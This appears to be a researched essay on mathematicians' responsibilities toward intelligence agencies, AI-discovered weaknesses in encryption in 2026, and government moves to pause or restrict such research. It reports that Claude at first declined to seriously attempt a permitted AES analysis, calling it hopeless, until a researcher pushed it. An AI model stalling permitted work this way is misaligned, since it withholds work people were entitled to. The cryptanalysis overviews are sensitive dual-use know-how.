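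Michael Shulman, a member of the team that received the Air Force's $7.5 million, made a similar argument in the discussion of Master's article. He was proud of the funding and called the US military "one of the greatest forces for good in the world today", often because of what it prevents others from doing. He suggested imagining a world without it. Leinster replied that he would not abolish the military overnight, since its sudden disappearance would cause terrible conflicts, but that this did not settle whether a mathematician should help strengthen it.

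Mathematicians from the NSA defended their work in the *Notices*. Richard George, who spent four decades at the agency, described colleagues who took the legal limits on their work seriously and answered to Congress and the courts. This oversight is an important part of the case for serving, because in a democracy voters and judges can correct an agency that goes wrong. On this view, a mathematician who overrides their decisions puts their own conscience above a public process.

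That process depends on the public and its representatives knowing what the agency does. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's documents soon showed that the agency was collecting records of most of their telephone calls. Devlin himself wrote about the NSA in the *Notices* in 2014 under the heading "A Betrayal of Trust". Drawing on his years on the project, he argued that blanket surveillance was highly unlikely to prevent an attack and diverted resources from methods that might.

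Devlin still believes that serving can be right, and he still admires the professionals he worked with. But as of 2026 he is shocked by the people in charge of American intelligence and defence. Mathematicians who choose to work for one government cannot choose which later government will inherit their work. A project can also have mixed aims from the start. Devlin's later work for the Army was meant to reduce deaths among soldiers and local civilians, but he acknowledges that the missions it served "clearly involved killing people". None of his research was classified, but his sponsors asked him each time to avoid publishing it, and he still keeps the details to himself.

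Two of Devlin's reasons are also in tension. If others would have used his mathematics anyway, they might also have done the good he hoped to do. The argument that others would do the work anyway weakens the case for joining about as much as the case for refusing, so the decision depends on whether the cause deserves help. The answer can change within one career. Kossak recalls that the Polish logician Janusz Onyszkiewicz helped organise a 1971 conference to protest against NATO's funding of another logic meeting. Onyszkiewicz was later interned for a year for his work with the Solidarity trade union, and he was defence minister when a democratic Poland joined NATO in March 1999.

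### The *Notices* debate after Snowden

Most critics of the NSA objected to mass surveillance and the sabotage of public standards, not to cryptography or even to spying on particular suspects. In December 2013 Alexander Beilinson, a prominent mathematician at the University of Chicago, wrote in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society that the society should cut its ties with the agency. He wanted work for the NSA to become as socially unacceptable as work for the KGB had been among many Soviet academics. Two months later Thomas Hales, known for his proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, explained the mathematics of Dual_EC_DRBG to the same readers. Articles for and against the agency continued to appear into 2015.

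Leinster, who works at Edinburgh, made the argument in Britain in *New Scientist* in April 2014 and suggested ways to refuse cooperation. Heads of department could refuse staff leave to work for GCHQ. Mathematical societies could reject the intelligence agencies' money, stop printing their job advertisements, or even expel members who worked on mass surveillance. He wrote that mathematicians should at least acknowledge that they had these choices.

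Few institutions acted. The American society published the debate in its journal but kept its links with the NSA. In Britain the Heilbronn Institute continued to share its researchers with GCHQ, and from 2020 the government distributed some of its additional funding for mathematics through the institute. Individuals did little more. Jonathan Korman and Wing-Yee Tong, in *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians*, found that 33 people from mathematics departments had signed the declaration Academics Against Mass Surveillance in about a year. A petition to save a mathematics institute's funding collected more than 2,000 signatures in a month. The two petitions may have reached different numbers of people, but a gap this large suggests that most mathematicians did not see surveillance as their concern.

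Cryptographers went a little further in May 2014, when members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), their main professional body, passed a resolution repudiating mass surveillance and the undermining of cryptographic standards. The resolution did not commit anyone to refusing work or money.

If the agency was the problem, the obvious remedy was to reform it, and most of the reform came from outside mathematics. A US appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful, and Congress ended the programme the following month. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that GCHQ's system for intercepting communications in bulk lacked adequate safeguards. Neither ruling depended on a boycott. Korman and Tong would probably reply that mathematicians still had to decide what to do in the meantime, since a court can take years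 to rule on a secret programme. They extend the doctor's rule "first do no harm" to teaching. A doctor must not poison patients or train a student to do so, and so a professor who places graduates at an agency should ask what they will do there.

### Choosing a topic

Rogaway thought that academic cryptographers had failed in their responsibilities well before any agency offered them a job. In his 2015 essay, first given as a lecture to the IACR, he argues that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can read, hide or prove what. Cryptographers therefore help decide who benefits when they choose which problems to solve, whatever their intentions.

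Rogaway's main evidence is a comparison of two early papers. In 1981 David Chaum proposed a way to hide who is writing to whom. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption, and each server in a chain removes one layer, waits for more messages to arrive and sends them on in a different order. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a rigorous definition of secure encryption. By October 2015 Chaum's paper had 4,481 citations and theirs had 3,818. For each paper, Rogaway took the ten most cited papers that cited it and looked up where they had appeared. The two lists had no journal or conference in common. The papers citing Goldwasser and Micali had appeared at the main cryptography and theory conferences, while those citing Chaum had appeared almost entirely elsewhere.

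Rogaway concludes that cryptographers had pushed aside the problem most relevant to surveillance. He considers whether Chaum's problem was too vague for mathematicians, but replies that they had embraced others that were harder to define. Twenty papers are a small sample, but it is striking that cryptographers did not formally define security for Chaum's scheme until 2003.

Rogaway also asks whom particular inventions favour. In identity-based encryption, Bob's email address serves as his public key, so Alice does not have to look one up. But a central authority issues everyone's private keys and can therefore read everyone's messages. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a given person is in the data. Rogaway objects that it treats the database owner as the good guy, when the owner is often the main threat. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method,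 told him that people can also add the noise themselves before handing over any data. Rogaway predicted that organisations would almost always choose a central database anyway.

That prediction was only partly right. The US Census Bureau used a central database in 2020, but by then Google and Apple had adopted the version Mironov described for some of their data. Rogaway also doubted that fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a company compute on data it cannot read, would ever be practical. In 2024 Apple began using a limited form of homomorphic encryption on iPhones, for example to look up an unknown caller without learning the number. Showing that a choice of topic has political effects is easier than predicting them, as Hardy's mistake about number theory had already suggested.

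Money affects these choices too. Rogaway examined papers from CRYPTO, a leading conference, that acknowledged American research grants. The share mentioning the Defense Department rose from less than 15 per cent between 2000 and 2010 to 65 per cent between 2012 and 2015. He advises cryptographers to think twice about accepting Defense Department grants. He also reports that in 1996 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from giving him a grant. The programme manager refused to go along with the NSA and was annoyed enough to tell Rogaway about it.

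His own research is an example of the alternative. He and two colleagues designed encryption that uses keys as large as a terabyte, which a spy could not easily copy out of a computer unnoticed. Each use of the key reads only a few hundred randomly chosen bits of it. Even if an intruder has extracted half as much information as the key contains, each bit read adds at least about 0.156 bits of uncertainty for the intruder, so reading about 820 bits gives 128 bits of security.

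The blog post *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016) largely agreed with Rogaway's essay but asked whether computer security, or the process of turning research into products, had failed rather than cryptography. One reader replied that cryptographers had produced very little worth turning into products. The spread of web encryption favours the blogger on this point. Web browsers loaded under a third of pages over encrypted connections in early 2014 and about four-fifths by 2020. The mathematics was decades old, and the change came largely from free certificates, automatic software and pressure from browser makers. The problem Rogaway cared about most, hiding who is talking to whom, remains much less well solved.

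Other mathematicians have let values guide their choice of topic. Baez called for a "green" mathematics to describe the biosphere and climate, and has tried to build it from category theory. More than 100 mathematicians have since joined him in applying category theory to real systems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place* (2026). However, choosing a peaceful topic does not prevent military involvement. Leinster wrote in 2020 that such involvement was a particular problem in applied category theory, where weapons manufacturers had sponsored a conference that year.

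### Oaths, courses and disclosure

Chandler Davis, who had written against military funding, proposed a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians in 1988. Such an oath would be harder to apply and enforce than doctors' duties are. A doctor usually knows who the patient is, while a cryptographer who helps one person may be harming another. Mathematicians also don't need a licence, so no board could take it away as a medical board can take away a doctor's. Chiodo considers an oath "necessary, but not sufficient" and adds a sequence of questions for each stage of a project, beginning with whether to start it.

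The American Mathematical Society published ethical guidelines in 2005, which Paul Ernest mentions in *A dialogue on the ethics of mathematics* (2016). Under these guidelines, mathematicians whose work may affect public safety or welfare should disclose its implications to their employers and, if necessary, to the public. For someone at the NSA, telling the public could be a crime, and the guidelines do not cover that case.

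There is little evidence on whether teaching mathematicians ethics changes what they do. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) calls the lack of data a central problem for the field. Chiodo's course has run every year since 2016 and students have received it well, but it is optional, so it probably attracts those who already care about ethics. Nobody seems to have compared their later careers with those of other students. Kossak doubts that courses can make people behave well and thinks people learn from role models instead, but he relies on his own experience, which is no more systematic than the evidence for courses.

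Experiments on other groups have had mixed results. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Those first told to consider the profession's code of ethics answered no differently from the rest. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths in a game that rewarded about 21,500 people for under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. But the players took the oath just before the temptation and knew exactly what would break it, whereas a graduate who swears to do no harm may not face a test for ten years and may not recognise it.

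Rules for disclosing flaws have a better record, perhaps because they specify an action and a date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, normally gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. By July 2019 manufacturers had met the deadline for about 96 per cent of the flaws. The rule mainly changed how manufacturers behaved, because they knew the team would eventually publish. Ninety days would be far too short to deal with an attack on the mathematics underlying a standard.

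## What weaknesses in encryption has AI found?

AI systems began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, had already found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. Those flaws were programmers' mistakes, which a patch can correct. The findings in the table concern the encryption methods themselves, which are much harder to repair.

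| Target | Public announcement in 2026 | Is any deployed system affected? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Anthropic, 28 July | No, HAWK was only a candidate |
| AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven | Anthropic, 28 July | No |
| RSA with 1,024-bit keys | Google DeepMind, early November | Only old systems that still use such short keys |
| Module lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Anthropic, 30 November | No |
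| Undisclosed, probably 256-bit elliptic curves | US agencies, 2 December | Yes, but the agencies have not said which |

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Like SQIsign, it was among the nine signature schemes that NIST kept under consideration in May 2026. It was the only one based on lattices (The Hacker News, 2026).

HAWK's private key reveals that a complicated-looking lattice is really a square grid. In a two-dimensional version with small numbers, Alice secretly picks the grid points (2, 1) and (5, 3), whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid. She publishes their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and the number 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13, which fixes the angle between them. Anyone can then work out that *x* copies of the first point plus *y* copies of the second give a point at a squared distance of 5*x*² + 26*xy* + 34*y*² from the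 origin.

To sign a message, Alice turns it into a target and uses her secret to find a nearby grid point. Others can check the distance with the three published numbers. To forge her signature, Eve needs the sides of the grid's squares, which are the combinations of length 1. Here they are *x* = 3, *y* = −1 and *x* = −5, *y* = 2. She could find these by trial and error in two dimensions, but even HAWK-256, the smallest version, has 512.

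A square grid also has symmetries. For instance, it looks the same after a reflection in one of its axes. Eve cannot see the axes, but she could find one if she had a rule for combining Alice's two points that carries out this reflection. The points that the reflection does not move lie along the axis, and they give her a side of a square. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a suitable symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice.

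According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found a symmetry that shortens an attacker's search for a HAWK-256 key. The expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of Mythos worked together. One dismissed the central idea as infeasible, a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

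The designers had published HAWK-256 as a target for attackers, and Anthropic says that the larger sizes intended for real use remain impractical to attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the result was still very damaging, because the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security and users would need keys twice as large to get the promised protection. HAWK's appeal was its efficiency. A HAWK-512 signature takes 555 bytes, compared with 666 for Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is already standardising and that the attack does not affect. A signature from HAWK-1024, the next size up, takes 1,221 bytes.

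Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before it published, and they withdrew the scheme from the competition. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they had pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far". No user had to change anything, because NIST had learned of the weakness before standardising the scheme, as it had with SIKE.

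### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Nobody has a useful attack on all ten, so researchers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview improved a 2013 attack on a seven-round version.

The attack belongs to a family called meet-in-the-middle. The simplest example is an attack on a message encrypted twice, with two different keys. An attacker who knows the message encrypts it with every possible first key and stores the results in a table. She then decrypts the ciphertext with every possible second key and looks for a match in the table. With a million possibilities for each key, this takes two million operations instead of the trillion needed to try every pair, but it requires storing a large table.

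In the older attack on AES, one stage had to look up each of 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" of the data that is the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup replaces 256. Similarly, if someone adds an unknown constant to every number in a list, the differences between neighbouring numbers don't change, so a table of differences can be used without guessing the constant. Mythos's fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, takes longer to compute, but combined with some other improvements it makes the attack between 200 and 800 times as fast.

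The attack is still impractical, even against the weakened cipher. The attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing with the same key. A billion computers, each encrypting a billion blocks a second, would need 1.3 million years to do this. The attacker must then perform about 2⁸⁹ further operations. Real AES-128 also has three more rounds than the weakened cipher, and the attack does not extend to them.

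Anthropic's preliminary results on other ciphers include a practical attack on a reduced version of LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has almost twice as many rounds, so the attack does not put its users at risk.

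### Short RSA keys and lattices

In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. The idea of sharing work between keys goes back to at least 1993, when Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, showed how an attacker could reuse part of the number field sieve's work for many numbers of similar size. This matters because thousands of old keys together may protect enough to justify the expense of breaking them, even if no single key does.

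NIST told US agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, and web browsers soon stopped accepting them. Some old equipment and mail servers still use them, so this result, unlike Anthropic's, applies to keys in use. The remedy is to switch to the longer keys that everyone else already uses.

Anthropic's papers of 30 November contain the quantum attack on module lattices described earlier. The attack takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it is far slower than guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM delivers, which takes at most 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Wang calls the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that is faster than others only on problems too large to arise in practice.

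Anthropic had shown the work to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers who published their assessment soon after the announcement. Soghoian sums up their verdict as being that the work was interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic agreed that there were no practical consequences, but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The announcement provoked a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers are still years away. Valsorda found it reassuring, because it showed that AI companies were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best attack they had found. This assumes that the companies would publish anything worse, and two days later it became clear that they had been withholding some discoveries.

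### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of National Security Systems, which handle classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

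The same day, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. They had consulted the companies and judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the government's advice that night. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

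The two official descriptions can both be true, although they sound contradictory. The NSA was addressing people whose information must stay secret for decades, and it counted quantum computers as part of the threat. The joint statement was for everyone, and it ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford to run it. In that case, it would be an immediate danger to a few valuable targets but not to the public.

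On 3 December, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). This reassurance is limited for anyone whose messages must stay secret for years, because an eavesdropper can store them now and decrypt them when the attack becomes easier. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted traffic for this purpose.

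Also on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their plans, starting with the most critical systems, and promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. An executive order from June had given federal agencies until 2030 to convert key exchange on their most important systems, 2031 to convert signatures, and 2035 to finish the rest. Soghoian complains that NIST named no algorithm and seemed to be discussing only the lattice papers, which were not what had alarmed people.

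On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a statement that their researchers had "separately" found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended. By the time of the statement, the NSA had begun to restrict the companies' research, Reuters reported the next day.

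The *New York Times* has since reported approximate dates from unnamed sources. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), Anthropic made its discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. "Reproduced" might mean that OpenAI knew what it was looking for, whereas "separately" suggests that it did not.

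### Why experts suspect 256-bit elliptic curves

The agencies and the companies have not named the methods affected. The belief that they are 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and Curve25519, started as an inference from a list. The NSA's guidance told operators to check for algorithms that it had not approved, and gave these examples:

- DSA, an old signature method
- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521
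- EdDSA, a newer signature method
- outdated Diffie–Hellman settings
- pairing-based cryptography, which combines pairs of points on special curves

Valsorda wrote the same day that the second item on the list covers P-256 and Curve25519 without naming them. EdDSA usually runs on Curve25519, and pairing-based systems mostly use groups with roughly 2²⁵⁶ elements. DSA and the old Diffie–Hellman settings have almost disappeared from the internet. RSA is not on the list, and 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 is acceptable under the guidance as a stopgap where post-quantum signatures are not yet available. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum attack would hardly be urgent without a big advance in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned none.

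The list alone proves little. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of these algorithms as broken, and that even before the guidance, the NSA did not approve any of them for its most sensitive systems. P-256 lost its approval in 2015. Copying out the old rules would have produced much the same list, whatever the AI companies had found.

Other evidence supports this. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may use it when an attack needs less computation than expected, even if nobody could carry it out. The *New York Times* report also concerns elliptic curves. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging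 to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, from 15 March 2027. Google would be unlikely to impose such a short deadline for one curve unless it believed that the curve was weak, although its engineers may be relying on the same NSA list as Valsorda. 256-bit curves therefore very likely offer less than the 128 bits of security that cryptographers had credited them with, but how much less is not public.

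Accounts conflict over whether RSA is affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on the problem and that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Wang cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA is unaffected. The NSA also recommends RSA as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a practical attack. Prince may just have been telling people what to replace, since a quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

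People also disagree about the urgency. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks readers have made too much of the advisories and calls the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. They spoke two days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were mathematical.

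If the inference is right, a lot of software is affected. Wang lists Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp among the programs that have used 256-bit curves by default. Many connections now combine Curve25519 with ML-KEM, and these stay private as long as ML-KEM is secure. Recordings of older connections lack this protection, and it cannot be added later.

A forger cannot alter past connections, so websites only need to replace their signature keys before attackers can break them. But a website cannot protect itself by replacing only its own keys. While browsers still trust even one vulnerable certificate authority, an attacker who works out that authority's private key can create a convincing certificate for any website. Chrome therefore has to stop trusting the old keys as well as start accepting new ones.

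### Time, money and people

Mythos needed little direction to find the AES attack, but a lot of checking. At first Claude would not seriously try, saying that AES was the most studied cipher of its kind and that nothing easy was left to find. An Anthropic researcher replied that the models "tend to think it is impossible" and needed a good deal of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, which contained no mathematics but told Claude to aim for research worth publishing and not to switch to an easier cipher. By the end of the third day Claude had come up with the Möbius Bridge. The project used about a billion tokens, the word fragments a language model produces, and cost about as much as the HAWK attack.

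Two researchers then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month satisfying themselves that the attack was correct, partly because they first had to learn the subject. The attack on HAWK-256 was far easier to check, since anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key. Green considers verification the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing "results that look real but are misleading" than at producing real ones. This slows academic research more than it would slow a spy or a criminal, who wants attacks that work on real traffic and can confirm that one works by using it.

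Human researchers had also done much of the thinking beforehand. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, cryptographers in the Netherlands, had made progress towards an attack on HAWK, and Van Gent believes that only "one modest step" was missing. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person reached similar results later the same week, although anyone who had heard that an attack existed would have had a strong hint. Green agrees that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, and thinks Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than people had.

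Combining known results can break encryption, as it did with SIKE, and a model that has read most of the literature can try such combinations using only computing time. Green pointed out in July that public-key cryptography is especially exposed because it relies on a handful of structured problems that too few people have studied. The reports about elliptic curves fit that assessment.

Anthropic put the cost of the HAWK attack at $100,000, which is less than many research grants and a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars a state would have needed for hardware to attack a 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman prime. The true cost is higher, because Anthropic's figure leaves out its researchers' time, the training of the model and any searches that found nothing. An outsider would also need access to a model as good as Mythos. But the Anthropic staff who ran these projects were not cryptographers,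 so a group with a strong enough model may no longer need to recruit the specialists that codebreaking agencies have always competed for.

The companies have not revealed what it cost to find the undisclosed weaknesses, which matter most, or how much their researchers contributed. The reported dates suggest how quickly a second group can catch up. GCHQ knew about RSA for about three and a half years before academics found it. If the *New York Times* is right, OpenAI was about a month behind Anthropic.

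## Should governments fund, steer or restrict AI-assisted mathematics?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. By then, both companies had stopped looking for more because the NSA had asked them to. Governments struggled to contain cryptographic research after the 1970s because it needed little more than talent and an ordinary computer. AI-assisted mathematics also needs advanced chips and models that are expensive to train, and a few companies control the best of both. Officials can therefore slow a whole line of research by talking to three firms. They can also pay for the mathematics they want, or decide who may use the models.

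### Paying for research

A funder can set a goal without choosing the theorems, as DARPA did with Exponentiating Mathematics, its programme to build an AI co-author for pure mathematicians. Whether the results are open depends on the contract. DARPA normally decides before making an award whether a project counts as fundamental research. If it does, the team can publish freely; otherwise it must ask DARPA first. DARPA also has a joint programme with the National Science Foundation, AI Forge, but involving a civilian partner does not guarantee open results without a contract term that does.

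Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled partly on DARPA, gives its programme directors similar freedom to choose projects. ARIA set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. It has paid mathematicians, including many category theorists, to develop languages in which an AI system could describe part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and prove that a proposed controller will keep it within safe limits. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so engineers would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. Much of this mathematics is public, although Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom-of-information law.

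UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British university research, leaves more to academics. Ministers set its budget and broad priorities, but experts choose the individual projects, a principle Parliament wrote into law in 2017. UKRI attaches some security conditions to its funding, expecting universities to check who their foreign partners are and to obey export law, whether or not a project relates to defence.

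Public money is most useful for work that no company would do for profit. Nobody can honestly sell an attack on ML-KEM, for instance, but everyone who relies on the standard benefits if independent researchers keep looking for one. Governments could also pay for computer-checked proofs that common encryption software does what its designers intended, which would rule out many of the programming mistakes that Mythos Preview found. Even this work is dual-use, since a proof that fails at a particular line of code may show an attacker where to look.

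Grants give a government little control over companies that do not need them. Anthropic and OpenAI found the undisclosed weaknesses while testing their own models, so no condition on a research grant would have applied.

### The pause

The pause followed months of private talks that began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to stop.

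The public learned of this in stages. On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had told its researchers to avoid mathematics that might break cryptography. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 December Reuters added Google to the list, citing two anonymous sources in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said that Google had nearly halted its research in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all three companies had complied.

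The same two sources described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies.

| Proposal | Whom it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances for sensitive cryptography research | Staff at American AI companies | Researchers at foreign companies |
| A first look for the NSA at significant findings | Companies that recognise a finding and report it | Discoveries made abroad or kept quiet |
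| Limits on commercial users who look for weaknesses | Customers of models that American companies host | People who run a downloaded model on their own computers |

Reuters could not establish whether the government wants to make these rules binding, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Nobody had announced a formal rule by 7 December, but *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported opposition from large technology companies and independent experts. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. Governments often require clearances for sensitive work done on their behalf, but rarely for theoretical science.

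A binding rule might not survive in court. Government lawyers decided in 1978 that officials could not make private scientists ask permission before sharing their cryptographic ideas, and judges took a similar view of source code in the 1990s. A private request avoids this problem because a company that agrees to it has nothing to challenge. But a company that wants approval for its next model may not feel free to refuse the NSA. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime".

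Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to limit users. They said in their joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards will block a lot of innocent work. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day about number theory or cryptography, and ten come from people trying to build an attack. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else will stop nine attackers and about 10,000 harmless requests. Some of the blocked users will be defenders, because someone who wants to test a system asks much the same questions as someone who wants to break it. A company could exempt researchers whose identity it has checked, but foreign academics and independent programmers would probably find it hardest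 to qualify.

### Restrictions on foreigners

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, then reversed the order. A government can impose such a ban quickly because the company controls the computers its models run on. But nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. Under such a ban, an American criminal could still use a model to find a flaw and sell it, while a Dutch cryptographer who would report the flaw would be shut out.

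A clearance rule would cause similar trouble inside the companies. They employ foreign experts worldwide, and according to Geo News, they would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. One source said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, which they could then no longer read. The loss could be serious in a field this international. For example, the designers of AES and the mathematicians who broke SIKE all worked in Belgium.

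China is also considering controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list, published on 16 October, of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover a Chinese company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

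The Chinese draft therefore tries to keep the models in China but does not restrict their answers, so a foreigner could use a Chinese company's website to find an attack on a 256-bit curve without breaching the draft. The NSA's limits on commercial users would leave the model available but block certain answers. Neither government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The case for control

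The main argument for control is that a mathematical attack can do damage long before anyone can replace the system it breaks. If someone published an attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve that needed little computing power, criminals could use it while banks, hospitals and governments were still finding out which of their systems relied on that curve. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, warned staff that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Information.

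In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called cryptography "a huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how the research proceeds and "who sees what when". His support is more credible because OpenAI would lose some freedom under such rules. But OpenAI also depends on the government's goodwill, so it would have had reason to agree in public whatever its leaders thought.

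Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, also thinks the government should decide, because somebody has to and it is the best equipped. He rejects the common claim that nobody can regulate mathematics, pointing out that states have restricted some of it for decades. He thinks a state that found an attack first would probably use it quietly, to spy and to steal commercial secrets or AI models, and would have little reason to cause visible chaos. That would make the danger less dramatic than Chen's warning suggests, but harder to notice.

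### The case against control

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign AI companies would do the research if American ones could not. The pause shows, as Mowshowitz says, that the government can stop this research at three companies, but on Soghoian's argument others would still make the discovery. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. Nic Carter, an investor whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects open Chinese models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, while Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve. These are informal guesses about AI models in general, and nobody outside the companies can test them against the undisclosed attacks.

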